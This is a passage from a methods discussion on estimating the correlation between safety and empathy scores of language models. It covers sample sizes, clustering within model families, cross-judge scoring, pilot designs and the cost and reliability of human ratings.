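Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, and estimating *ρ* takes more. In the worked matrix, once averaging has removed the random error, one method's safety scores correlate at 0.29 with another's empathy scores, while the two methods' scores for the same construct correlate at 0.57. With 50 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.29 runs from about 0.01 to 0.52. Dividing by 0.57 gives a nearly useless range for *ρ* of about 0.01 to 0.92. With 200 models, the range is about 0.27 to 0.71.

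Models from the same family provide less information than the same number of independent models. Suppose researchers test five models from each of ten families, and the scores of any two models in a family correlate at 0.7 on safety and at 0.7 on empathy. If safety and empathy are unrelated, these 50 models provide about as much information on the correlation between them as 17 independent models. Researchers should therefore add new families rather than more versions of the same one, resample whole families when they calculate confidence intervals, and check whether the result holds when they leave out each family in turn.

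### What a small team can do

A team that already has its models' responses can start by having a second judge, from another company, score them for both safety and empathy. This costs about as much as the original scoring and fills in the whole matrix. The resulting estimate of *ρ* will probably be too high, because the judges may share biases. If those biases push safety and empathy scores in the same direction, the estimate is a rough upper limit, and a low value would be good evidence against a strong link between the two qualities.

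*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small crossed pilot with a wide range of judges before the main study. In its applications, the choice of judge was most often the largest source of variance, while repeated runs contributed much less. A pilot with 100 responses, two qualities, three judges and five wordings takes 3,000 requests, compared with the about 1.24 million model calls that Zhang and colleagues made. The team can use the pilot to decide whether to spend the rest of its budget on judges, wordings or scenarios.

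Any money left over should go to human ratings. Contreras paid 151 people $2.50 each, about $380 before any platform fees, for 906 sets of ratings covering all five qualities. Each model's score came from a median of 37 sets, and the reliability of the scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 across the qualities. Reaching 0.80 would take roughly two and a half to nine times as many ratings. Many teams could still afford that, although hiring clinicians would cost much more.

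If the team cannot test 50 models, it can correlate scores across individual responses instead. A correlation of 0.20 across 300 independent responses has a confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.31. The team can first subtract each model's average scores so that differences between models don't affect the correlation. The result may differ from the correlation across models.

When the team checks judges against people, it should also compare correlations calculated in the same way. On task quality, Mukherjee and colleagues' judges correlated at 0.42 with individual people, slightly below the 0.47 between two individual people. The judges' correlation with the average of three people was higher, at 0.52, because averaging removes noise. Comparing that 0.52 with the 0.47 would wrongly suggest that the judges agreed with people better than people agreed with one another.
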